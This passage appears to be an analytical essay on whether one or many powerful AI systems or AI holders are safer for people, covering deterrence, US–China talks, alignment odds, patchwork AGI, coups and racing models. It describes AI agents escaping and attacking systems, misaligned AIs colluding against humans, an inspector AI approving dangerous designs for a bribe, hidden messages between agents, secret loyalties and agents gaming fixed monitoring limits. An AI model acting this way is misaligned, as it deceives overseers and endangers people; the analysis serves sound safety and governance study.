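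These arguments are compatible, because one is about how many states can stop a project and the other is about how many can start one. MAIM would be most stable with few builders and many potential saboteurs. That combination may be hard to achieve, since the best tools for breaking into a data centre will probably come from advanced AI. But some sabotage does not require AI. The Netherlands, home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, could slow a project considerably by refusing to supply or service them. Countries in that position could strengthen deterrence without becoming competitors, and an export ban is less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

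### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about some of these dangers. When Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended on 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council called the same agreement an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Donald Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name does not mean the talks cover only systems far beyond human ability. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

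The US and Chinese governments still had to work out what their AI incident channel was for. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that they could use it when an autonomous AI agent breaks into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

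By November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the two countries were establishing the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the United States also expects to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release.

A working channel could prevent a war over an attack that neither government ordered. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power station, Washington could quickly say that it had not ordered the attack, and might offer to help stop it. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe this, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The channel will be more useful if the two sides have already shared enough technical information to check such claims.

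MAIM would require much more than this. The announced terms cover warnings and exchanges of views but do not limit AI development or provide for inspections. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship currently allows. He added that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Tan predicts that even a serious AI accident would not slow such a race, because winning would remain just as advantageous. The incidents of 2026 have so far led to a way for the two governments to warn each other, but both continue to compete.

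## Whether several AI systems are safer for people than one

Deterrence that protects AI actors from each other does not necessarily protect people. If the actors are AI systems with goals of their own, they could reach a lasting peace in which none of them cares about human interests. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still think people would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one. All their safety advice assumes this, and they note that readers who think a single system is safer can reverse the advice.

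### The 10% thought experiment

An AI system is *aligned* if it shares human values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population of systems survives, about 10% of them will be aligned and can advocate for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the second outcome is better for people, as long as the aligned systems amount to a "critical mass".

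They do not say how large a critical mass is, and the chance that people get the aligned systems they need depends heavily on its size. The table gives that chance under four assumptions. In the first three, each system's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Number of systems | One aligned system is enough | A twentieth must be aligned | A fifth must be aligned | All succeed or fail together |
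|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 41% | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% | 26% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 82% | 7% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 0.2% | 10% |

As the number of systems grows, the aligned share settles near 10%. This helps people if they need a twentieth of the systems to be aligned, but hurts them badly if they need a fifth. If they need a fifth, thirty systems give them a 7% chance of having enough, which is worse than their chance with a single system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that safety might keep rising with the number of systems, but people who need a fifth to be aligned are safer with five systems than with thirty.

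People might need more than a fifth. If any misaligned system could kill everyone by itself, for instance with an engineered disease that the others couldn't stop, every system would have to be aligned. With two systems, people would then have a 1% chance of surviving. Even if each system had a 99% chance of being aligned, people would have only a 37% chance with a hundred systems.

It is doubtful too that the systems' chances of being aligned are independent, because developers copy each other's methods and run many copies of the same model. If five companies each run a million copies, there are five million systems but at most five independent chances of alignment. Uncertainty about the 10% figure also correlates their outcomes. Suppose it is equally likely that today's training methods produce aligned systems 20% of the time and that they never do. The average is still 10%, but the chance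 that at least one of ten systems is aligned falls from 65% to 45%.

If people need a fifth of thirty systems to be aligned, the same uncertainty raises their chance of having enough from 7% to 29%, because the alignment methods may work better than expected.

The argument therefore rests mainly on the assumption that a small aligned minority can protect people from a much larger misaligned majority. If that is true, having more independent systems makes people safer, but otherwise independence makes matters worse, because the aligned minority will almost certainly be too small to protect them.

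### What an aligned minority could do for people

Suppose the surviving systems divide the world's resources equally, and the aligned ones use their share for people. Humanity then gets about a tenth of everything, instead of a 10% chance of getting all of it. The average is the same, but a guaranteed tenth is far better for anyone who mainly wants people to survive and live well, since a small part of what superintelligences could produce would support everybody. It is no better for someone who wants as much of the universe as possible to serve human values.

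Aligned systems also have to keep their share of resources. They may grow more slowly than their rivals because they spend resources on protecting people and refuse to use some methods. If their resources grow by 10% a year while everyone else's grow by 20%, an initial 10% share falls to about 4% in ten years and to less than 1% in thirty. They would then have little influence to use on people's behalf.

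Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people could also have some influence when most systems are misaligned, by joining coalitions as small states do. Suppose two AI systems have 48 and 47 units of power, people have 5, and any side with more than half the total prevails. Neither system can prevail without an ally, so each has a reason to seek an alliance with people. But if both systems' power grows tenfold while people's stays at 5, the stronger system has 480 units against 475 for everyone else and can prevail alone.

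Even before that, people are valuable as allies only if a bare majority of power is enough to guarantee victory. If more power only improves the odds, as in the ratio form of the contest success function with m = 1, human support raises the stronger system's chance of victory only from 50.5% to 53%, so people cannot ask for much in return.

Small states owe much of their influence to rules that give them a vote, but a vote may not be enough. In the early European Economic Community, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers, where a qualified majority required 12. The other members each had two or four votes, so their votes could never total exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. In a world with several AI systems, people would need rules that guaranteed them certain protections whether or not their support was decisive.

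### People as casualties of AI conflict

AI systems at war with each other could kill people without meaning to, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity might become a "civilian casualty" of a long war. An attack on a rival's power supply could cut power to hospitals and water pumps. A system might release a disease to kill the technicians who maintain its enemy's data centres, and the disease would spread to everyone else.

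An aligned AI system could even make people a target. If it cares about human lives and its enemy does not, the enemy can threaten to kill people unless the aligned system gives in. The enemy would have no reason to make that threat to a rival indifferent to people. Hostages might also suffer terribly without dying, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein include extreme suffering, along with extinction, among the threats that could change their conclusion.

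That verdict depends on how common such wars are. Suppose ten independent systems give people a 65% chance of a good start, but every year afterwards there is a 1% chance of a war that kills everyone. After about 187 years, people's chance of having survived falls below the 10% they would have had with a single, permanently peaceful system. If the annual risk is 5%, this takes 37 years.

The risk of a fatal war may fall over time, because the systems might reach agreements or build better defences. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every 20 years, about three-quarters of such worlds never have the war, so people keep a chance of roughly 48%. A multipolar world is therefore much safer if the risk falls towards zero than if it stays constant.

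A single system may also be dangerous before it takes control. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that anyone who expects one AI system to take over has a reason to strike first. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this leads to a war that kills everyone. If the single system has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that people avoid such a war and get an aligned system is 8%. The loss is larger when alignment is more reliable, with a 90% chance falling to 72%.

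### The case that misaligned systems would unite against people

The Foresight Institute also published *Gaming the Future*, a book that expresses the hope that a variety of AI systems will check one another as the branches of the American government do. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) replies that such systems might respect checks and balances among themselves but still act as an unchecked government towards people.

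Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, makes a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin*. He thinks that if twenty superintelligences with different goals existed alongside humanity, the obvious result would be that they cooperate with each other and leave people out. Superintelligences may be able to check whether a promise is reliable by examining each other's code. People cannot reason dependably about a superintelligence's code, so they cannot take part in agreements that rely on such checks.

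He thinks this would also defeat the plan of using one AI system to check another's work. In his example, one system wants to fill the universe with staples and designs tiny machines for its human owners. A second system, which wants paperclips, inspects the designs for danger. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that approves a dangerous design. If the inspector can verify the commitment, both do better by deceiving the humans. The designer could also hide the code for a new superintelligence in the design, written so that the inspector can see that the superintelligence would divide the universe between the two systems.

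*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that such an alliance could form for ordinary reasons. Powerful parties often exploit weaker ones together, even when they hate each other, because they can negotiate with each other faster and more precisely than with their victims. The essay compares humanity to a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. The tribe offers to help one nation against the other, but the nations' diplomats meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. At each meeting, they can use the tribe's offer as leverage or make each other a better one.

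AI systems could also hide messages to each other in ordinary text without human overseers noticing. Once free of human control, they could build a central authority that gave weight to each system's goals and kept the peace. The essay argues that they would have no reason to include people, because each extra party to the agreement would leave less for the others.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that he expects human extinction by default because superintelligent AI, even if it did not hate people, could pursue its goals better without them.

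People are also a tempting target because they are weak. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a war between AI systems and humanity would resemble a conventional war, and that contest success functions therefore suit it better than their own Lag-Attack-Defense model. In the ratio form with m = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. Suppose AI systems A and B each have a strength of 45, people have 10, and the winners divide a prize of 100. If A and B attack people together, they win 90% of the time, and an equal split gives each of them 45 on average. If A and people attack B, they win 55% of the time. A would then need at least 82 of the 100 after a win to average 45, which would leave at most 18 for people.

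People may also be more dangerous to existing AI systems than their present strength suggests, because they can build more systems. Two systems that each expect half the world's resources would get only a tenth each if people created eight equal rivals. This gives the existing systems a common interest in stopping human AI development. They might be able to do so without killing everyone, by taking control of the factories that make advanced chips. But without those factories, people would be much less able to resist whatever the systems did next.

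### Why such an alliance might fail

The conspirators have to trust each other. In the example, if A thinks there is only a 70% chance that B will share the prize after they defeat humanity, and that A will otherwise get nothing, attacking people is worth 31.5 to A instead of 45. People could then ask for as much as 42 in return for helping A against B, and A would still do better by siding with them.

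They would have their own trust problem, because nothing would force A to pay them after B was gone. Still, people can use courts and long-established property law to make their own promises believable, while AI systems planning to overthrow those institutions cannot use them to enforce a bargain. A system with modest wants might accept a small but dependable reward for exposing the plot, though one that wanted most of the universe probably would not.

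Having several AI systems helps people most by making it more likely that at least one could warn them of a conspiracy among the others. If twenty systems each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there is an 88% chance that at least one is, and it could warn people even if it was far too weak to defeat the others. The conspirators might respond by recruiting only systems they trusted, or by making the evidence too complicated for people to judge. A misaligned system could also accuse an innocent rival. A warning is most useful when it leads to something people can check themselves, such as an unauthorised copy of a model running on a particular server.

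In the comments on *A Common-Sense Case*, one critic argues that partly aligned systems would be natural partners because they share a concern for people. The critic compares this concern to the democratic values that united the Allies in the Second World War, and argues that misaligned systems would have only a temporary common interest. Another commenter suggests running AI as a service that forgets each request after answering it, so that it has little opportunity to conspire. This might work for a tool that assesses one medical treatment at a time, but it is less promising for systems that act on their own, because long projects require memory.

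The first critic also disputes the colonial analogy, pointing out that colonising nations fought each other constantly, that local peoples took sides, and that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. Rivalry among strong powers did not protect most weaker peoples, but it gave some of them a chance to defend themselves. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. Yet Ethiopia bought rifles from competing European powers and defeated an Italian invasion in 1896.

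AI systems might also avoid attacking people because of the precedent it would set. If ten systems accept that the strong may eliminate the weakest party, each has to fear that it will be the weakest once people are gone. If they keep applying the rule, only one system will eventually be left. But the systems might agree only not to attack each other, and then see no danger to themselves in attacking people. The precedent would worry them more if the line between people and AI were blurred, for example because some people had merged with AI or because the weaker systems were as far behind the strongest as people were.

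Institutions could have a similar effect. If the same courts and property rules protect AI systems from each other and people from AI systems, an attack on people would put that protection at risk. The economic rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would give AI systems a stake in this protection. But the systems could instead build the central authority described above and exclude people. Suppose people own 5 units of resources that the systems could seize. The systems would leave people alone if replacing the shared institutions took 10 units, but not if it took 3. Superintelligences may find it easy to design new institutions, so this protection is probably strongest early on, while AI systems still rely on human courts, banks and electricity companies.

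In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) agrees that extinction is a serious possibility but disputes that it is almost certain, partly because developers might design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral, so that it would consult people even when it was strong enough to ignore them. If developers could build such a system reliably, the number of systems would matter much less, since a single humble superintelligence might be safer than twenty that left people alone only because they distrusted each other.

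### General intelligence from many agents

In the cases discussed so far, each AI system has its own goals, and people could in principle ask whether it is aligned. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a case where that question may not be enough in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear in a network of weaker agents, which they call a "patchwork AGI". They define AGI as AI able to do any task that people routinely do.

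In one example, an agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse trends. The first agent then writes the summary. None of the four could produce the report alone. A network with enough specialists, and a good way of finding the right one for each job, might eventually be able to do almost anything. Businesses have a reason to build such networks, since a cheap specialist is often good enough and a frontier model costs too much for most tasks.

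A network might cross the threshold without anyone noticing. Its abilities could grow gradually as agents joined, or jump when someone introduced better software for distributing the work. People might do narrow jobs within a network that set its own objectives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems that no member can solve alone, and for clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information over long periods.

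This complicates the 10% thought experiment, because a group can behave badly even if each member does what its owner wants. Pricing programs, for example, can learn to keep prices high without communicating, so customers pay more even though each program serves its owner. A population of agents might therefore harm people even if every agent passed its alignment test. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

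It also becomes harder to tell how many independent actors there are. Even a thousand agents with different owners could function as one patchwork AGI, and people would then depend on the goals of a single actor, as in a unipolar world. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may be copies of one base model, which would reduce disagreement within the group. Less disagreement makes the group more capable, but it also removes some of the mutual distrust that might have protected people.

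Their main proposal is to govern the market in which agents deal with each other. Every agent would have an identity that it could not forge, tied to a legally responsible owner. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast. Agents would leave a deposit before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if an independent overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. If an agent could keep a gain of 20 from a harmful act even when caught, and overseers caught it half the time, the deposit would have to be above 40 to deter it. This scheme deters by punishment but avoids the volunteer's dilemma, because the market imposes the penalty automatically and no third party has to risk anything.

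An earlier proposal, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), distinguishes markets by how easily their effects can reach the human economy. A sealed market would stop a crash among AI agents from spreading to people but would be much less useful. According to the paper, the degree of separation will probably vary by sector and be stricter where the risks are higher.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that many agents might be easier to govern than one AGI, since regulators could watch transactions instead of trying to understand an opaque mind. This is plausible only if regulators can see what the agents exchange. Agents could hide messages in ordinary text, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face together in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to learn to stay just below any fixed limit, and therefore propose keeping some limits secret.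 They warn that human reviewers could be overwhelmed, and that careful agents may lose business to faster ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety.

Tomašev and colleagues would add three more layers of protection to the market rules: safety requirements for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. They accept that their scheme depends on the layers failing for largely unrelated reasons. If each of the four layers failed independently 10% of the time, all four would fail together once in 10,000 cases. If there was also a 5% chance of a single cause that defeated them all, such as a flaw in a model that every layer relied on, all four would fail in slightly more than one case in 20.

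Tomašev and colleagues also want to prevent any agent or group of agents from accumulating too much computing power, because a dominant group could resist correction. But enforcing that limit requires authority over the whole market. They warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could take control of the enforcement system and use it against everyone else.

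## Monopoly and competition among those who hold AI

People could stay in charge of advanced AI and still use it against each other. If one government or company holds all of it, everyone else depends on how that holder behaves. If many hold it, they may race, go to war, or hand more and more decisions to machines because their competitors are doing the same.

### The case for a single holder

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it can end races and wars. Two rivals might both prefer to spend another year on safety tests, but neither will wait unless it trusts the other to wait too. A single holder can take the extra year without falling behind a competitor.

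In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been harmless or useful, but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs, for instance, might have been simple enough for anybody to build at home. He argued that to survive such a discovery, the world would need extremely effective policing and a reliable way to make states cooperate, both of which a singleton could provide.

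If each project that builds a powerful AI system has an independent 2% chance of causing a worldwide disaster, the risk is 2% with one project and 18% with ten. This comparison understates the risk from a single project, which would build many systems over the years, each with its own chance of causing a disaster.

Some proposals would merge only the Western projects. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but its effect on the race with China is uncertain. A faster American project might gain a long enough lead to slow down, or it might frighten China into speeding up. The merged project might not be faster, because more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas could offset the benefit of having more computing power in one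 place.

Security is easier when there are fewer places to break into. If thieves have an independent 20% chance of stealing the model from each of five laboratories, they have a 67% chance of stealing at least one. A merged project could be twice as likely to be robbed as each laboratory and still make a theft less likely overall. But a theft from it would do more harm, because the thieves would get the combined work of all five.

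In the summary of its note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the research organisation Forethought says it is very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development would be good or bad. It tentatively guesses that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power. It recommends working on how to run either one project or several well, instead of trying to make a single project more likely.

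### Tyranny and the loss of outside correction

Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died and the successors wanted something different, soldiers and officials deserted, a foreign power won a war, or citizens saw that people across the border lived better. Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government could last far longer than past dictatorships because it would have no foreign rivals. AI could weaken the other checks, since machines that do the work of police and soldiers need not desert and could keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.02%, the average would be 5,000 years.

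A single power can do lasting damage without being cruel, because nobody outside it can correct its mistakes. The geographer Jared Diamond illustrated this by comparing Europe with China. When the king of Portugal refused to pay for Columbus's voyage, Columbus tried other courts until Castile agreed. In fifteenth-century China, one court could end the whole country's great ocean voyages, and its admirals had no other Chinese court to turn to.

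Competition can also improve safety. A company has a commercial reason to point out a flaw in its rival's AI, and its engineers know enough to find one. If all those engineers worked for one project, outsiders might lack the skill to check it. OpenAI, a leading developer, accepts part of this argument. Its November 2026 memo *People must remain in control of the future* lists preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of commercial competition.

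Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton can be a democratic republic with courts and elections that correct it from inside. Such a republic would be much less dangerous than a dictatorship, but it would be hard to keep democratic once a few of its officials controlled machines that could do most of the work of governing.

### Seizing power from within

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. They are most concerned about AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters.

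The first danger is that leaders could replace human staff with AI that is loyal only to them. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people sometimes refuse orders that obedient machines would carry out. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, but special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

Secret loyalties are a second danger. The head of an AI company could train its systems to serve him or her personally while appearing to serve the customer. The abstract of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the example of autonomous military robots, which might pass every security test and then turn on the government that bought them.

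The third is exclusive access. A few senior people in a project or a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power gradually until they could stage a coup. A centralised project makes this easier because nobody outside it would have similarly capable AI to help them resist.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to oversee the projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider.

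The last measure, diversifying among providers, can lower or raise the risk of a coup. Suppose each provider has a 10% chance of having built in a secret loyalty. A government that relies on one provider for all its military AI has a 10% chance of depending on a disloyal one. If it divides its forces equally among three, the chance that at least two are disloyal is under 3%, and even then the two might be loyal to different people. But the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 27%. Diversifying therefore helps only if a third of the forces cannot carry out a coup alone.

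The number of AI projects involves a similar trade-off. Ten projects have ten leaders who might be tempted to attempt a coup, but each would face nine others with comparable AI who could help the government resist. If there were only one project, a single successful coup could determine who rules everyone.

### A race between developers

Competition has dangers of its own, and the best-known model of them is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI:

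- Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI is a success with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds.

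The number e measures the teams' *enmity*. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams differ little in skill, and the one that takes the most risk wins.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all of them choose the same level of safety and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning gives it s on average and losing gives it s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more. Its lower safety matters only if it wins, so the loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

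se/μ = 1/n

This gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Additional teams are dangerous here because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but still gets the same advantage from cutting corners.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the two most capable teams matter. Suppose the leader has safety level s and a capability lead of Δ. To win, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it stays behind. The leader can therefore raise its safety to s = Δ/e before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the second team. With e at 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Adding teams raises the risk because the top two are likely to be closer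 in capability.

In the remaining version, each team knows only its own capability. Each team then chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risks than strong ones. The table shows the chance of disaster in all three versions when e is 0.5.

| Teams | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
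| 5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 10 | 4 | 20% | 34% | 44% |

More teams mean more danger, with one exception. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill, going from two teams to five slightly lowers the risk. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

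The other surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about their abilities. Two such teams take full precautions, while two that can compare their abilities may take almost none. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. Their conclusion is about knowledge of capabilities, however. Knowledge of a rival's precautions could have a different effect, because it would let teams agree to be careful and check that the agreement was being kept.

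Lower enmity between teams always reduces the chance of disaster. With five teams, μ at 1 and no information, that chance falls from 80% to 60% when enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, and to zero when enmity falls to 0.2. Rivals could reduce their enmity by agreeing in advance to share the winnings. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest encouraging teams to merge.

One of the model's strong assumptions, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, is that a disaster affects every firm equally. If an accident harmed only the careless team, coming second would be less painful and everyone would take fewer risks. In the model, a team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety, so the model leaves out the risk that a monopoly makes an honest mistake or misuses its power. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human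 participants, provides some evidence that weaker teams take more risks.

The model also treats safety only as a burden. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes an opposite effect he calls the "Race to the Top". Recruits who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in adopting it. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that racing on both safety and capabilities isn't worthwhile if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Practices that attract staff can spread without any agreement, but this probably won't happen with practices that delay a product by months.

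### Losing influence without an attack

Competition might ruin people even if no AI disobeys and no one attacks anyone. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells several stories of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In them, humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person or machine is the cause.

In the best-known story, companies begin to automate their management. Those that do so grow faster, so the others either automate too or fail. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other in metals, machines and electricity, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their board members can no longer follow what the companies do, but shareholders are getting rich and no company can slow down without falling behind its competitors. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need but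 machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch calls the competition behind this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, a process that continues much as before no matter who carries out its parts. If one company's managers reconsider taking part, another company takes its customers.

A company whose AI was truly aligned with its shareholders might still poison their water, because those shareholders may bear only a small part of the damage it does. Imagine ten companies that can each gain 10 by polluting a river. Each polluter does 30 units of harm, spread equally among the shareholders of all ten, so its own shareholders lose 3 and gain 7 overall. If all ten pollute, each group of shareholders gains 10 and loses 30. Perfectly loyal AI managers would still produce this result unless something stopped them. They could also help their shareholders negotiate a ban, so the danger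 depends on whether AI improves people's ability to make agreements as fast as it improves production.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry from companies to the rest of society. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create ideas and pass them on. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, the institutions lose much of their reason to give people what they want.

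A government that gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages has to take a general strike seriously. If AI does most of the work and those taxes provide only 10%, the government can ignore the strike. Governments that rely on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many of them are not democracies.

Losses in one area also make losses in others harder to resist. People with less money have less influence over politics, and a government that no longer needs them has less reason to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without any single AI breakthrough or hostile system, and could end in a permanent catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version of the process, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford what they need to survive. It concludes that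 much of the protection has to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People might interrupt it, since they would notice falling wages well before they lost the vote. In a democracy, they could tax AI or share its profits while politicians still needed their support. This reply is weaker where governments fear falling behind a foreign rival, because they would see anything that slowed automation as helping that rival.

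Monopoly would not necessarily prevent gradual disempowerment either. Without competitors, a single holder of AI could choose to keep people involved, but it would need them no more than competing holders would.

### Why deterrence does not help

In Critch's and Kulveit's scenarios, nobody is considering an attack, so deterrence has no decision to influence. Investigators could know every detail of every contract in the production web and still find no attacker to punish. Each step might be legal, profitable and welcomed at the time by the people it affects.

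Additional third parties don't help, because they are automating too. A state that has automated its own economy is unlikely to sanction another for doing the same. Even if it did, automation would continue, because other companies would take over the business of any company that stopped.

A rule that binds everyone could help. If all ten companies in the river example had to pay for the harm they did, none would lose its place to a competitor by behaving well. Like deterrence, such a rule relies on penalties, but it also requires a common authority to set the rule and apply it to everyone. Threats of retaliation between rivals don't provide that authority. They may also make things worse, because a state that needs the best AI to deter its enemies has one more reason to automate its army and its research as quickly as possible.

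### Polarity and war among states

Two famous articles from 1964 disagree about whether war is more likely with two great powers or with several. Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued that several are safer. When there are more powers, each can give less attention to any one rival and is more likely to share some interest with a state it quarrels with. A rival's new weapons are also less alarming when they might be meant for someone else.

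Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is safer than one with several. Each superpower knows whom to watch, so it is less likely to misjudge who will oppose it, and it is strong enough not to depend on its allies. With several powers, each must guess what all the others will do, and each may leave it to the others to stop an aggressor. Waltz accepted that two superpowers would overreact to small events, but he thought this was less dangerous than miscalculation.

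Deutsch and Singer's argument that more powers make the world safer holds only if dividing attention reduces the risk of war within each pair faster than adding powers increases the number of pairs. Suppose two powers that give each other their full attention have a 1% chance of war each year. Five powers form ten pairs, and each power can give each rival a quarter of its attention. If the risk within a pair falls in proportion to attention, each pair has a 0.25% chance of war and the total is about 2.5%, which is worse than with two powers. If it falls with the square of attention, each pair has a chance of about 0.06% and the total is about 0.6%, which is better.

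Historical tests have not settled the matter. In 1972, Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared how concentrated power was among the major states with how much war they fought between 1820 and 1965. In the nineteenth century there was less war when power was spread more evenly, but in the twentieth there was less when it was concentrated. Edward Mansfield found in 1992 that wars between major powers were most common at middling levels of concentration. Ted Hopf, who studied Europe between 1495 and 1559, found in 1991 that a change from several powers to two made little difference to the amount of war, and that the balance between attack and defence mattered more.

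A single superpower has not brought general peace. Nuno Monteiro pointed out in 2011 that the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the end of the Cold War. These wars were against much weaker states, however, and no two great powers fought each other in that time.

This evidence transfers poorly to AI. The Cold War is the main example of a world with two great powers, and nuclear weapons may explain its peace better than the number of powers does. No state has ever had a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world, so history contains no fully unipolar outcome. Great powers have risen and fallen over decades, while a takeoff might take weeks. Past rulers also needed their people to fight and pay for their wars, which those who hold AI might not. Hopf's result may be the most relevant finding, because it suggests looking at the balance between attack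 and defence before counting the actors.

### A few powers under one agreement

There are options between a single holder of AI and uncontrolled competition among many. After 1815, five European powers agreed to settle their disputes by consultation, an arrangement historians call the Concert of Europe. They fought small states and rebels, but not each other, until the Crimean War of 1853–56. The arrangement kept the powers independent while removing some of the dangers of rivalry. It did little for their subjects, and the powers sometimes helped each other crush revolts.

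Several governments could own an AI project together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, though Forethought describes the series as unfinished and does not plan to continue it. The series uses Intelsat, the organisation that a group of states founded in 1964 to run communication satellites, as one model for such a project. Forethought's podcast about the series describes this approach as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science project, and discusses which voting rules might make an American-led coalition workable.

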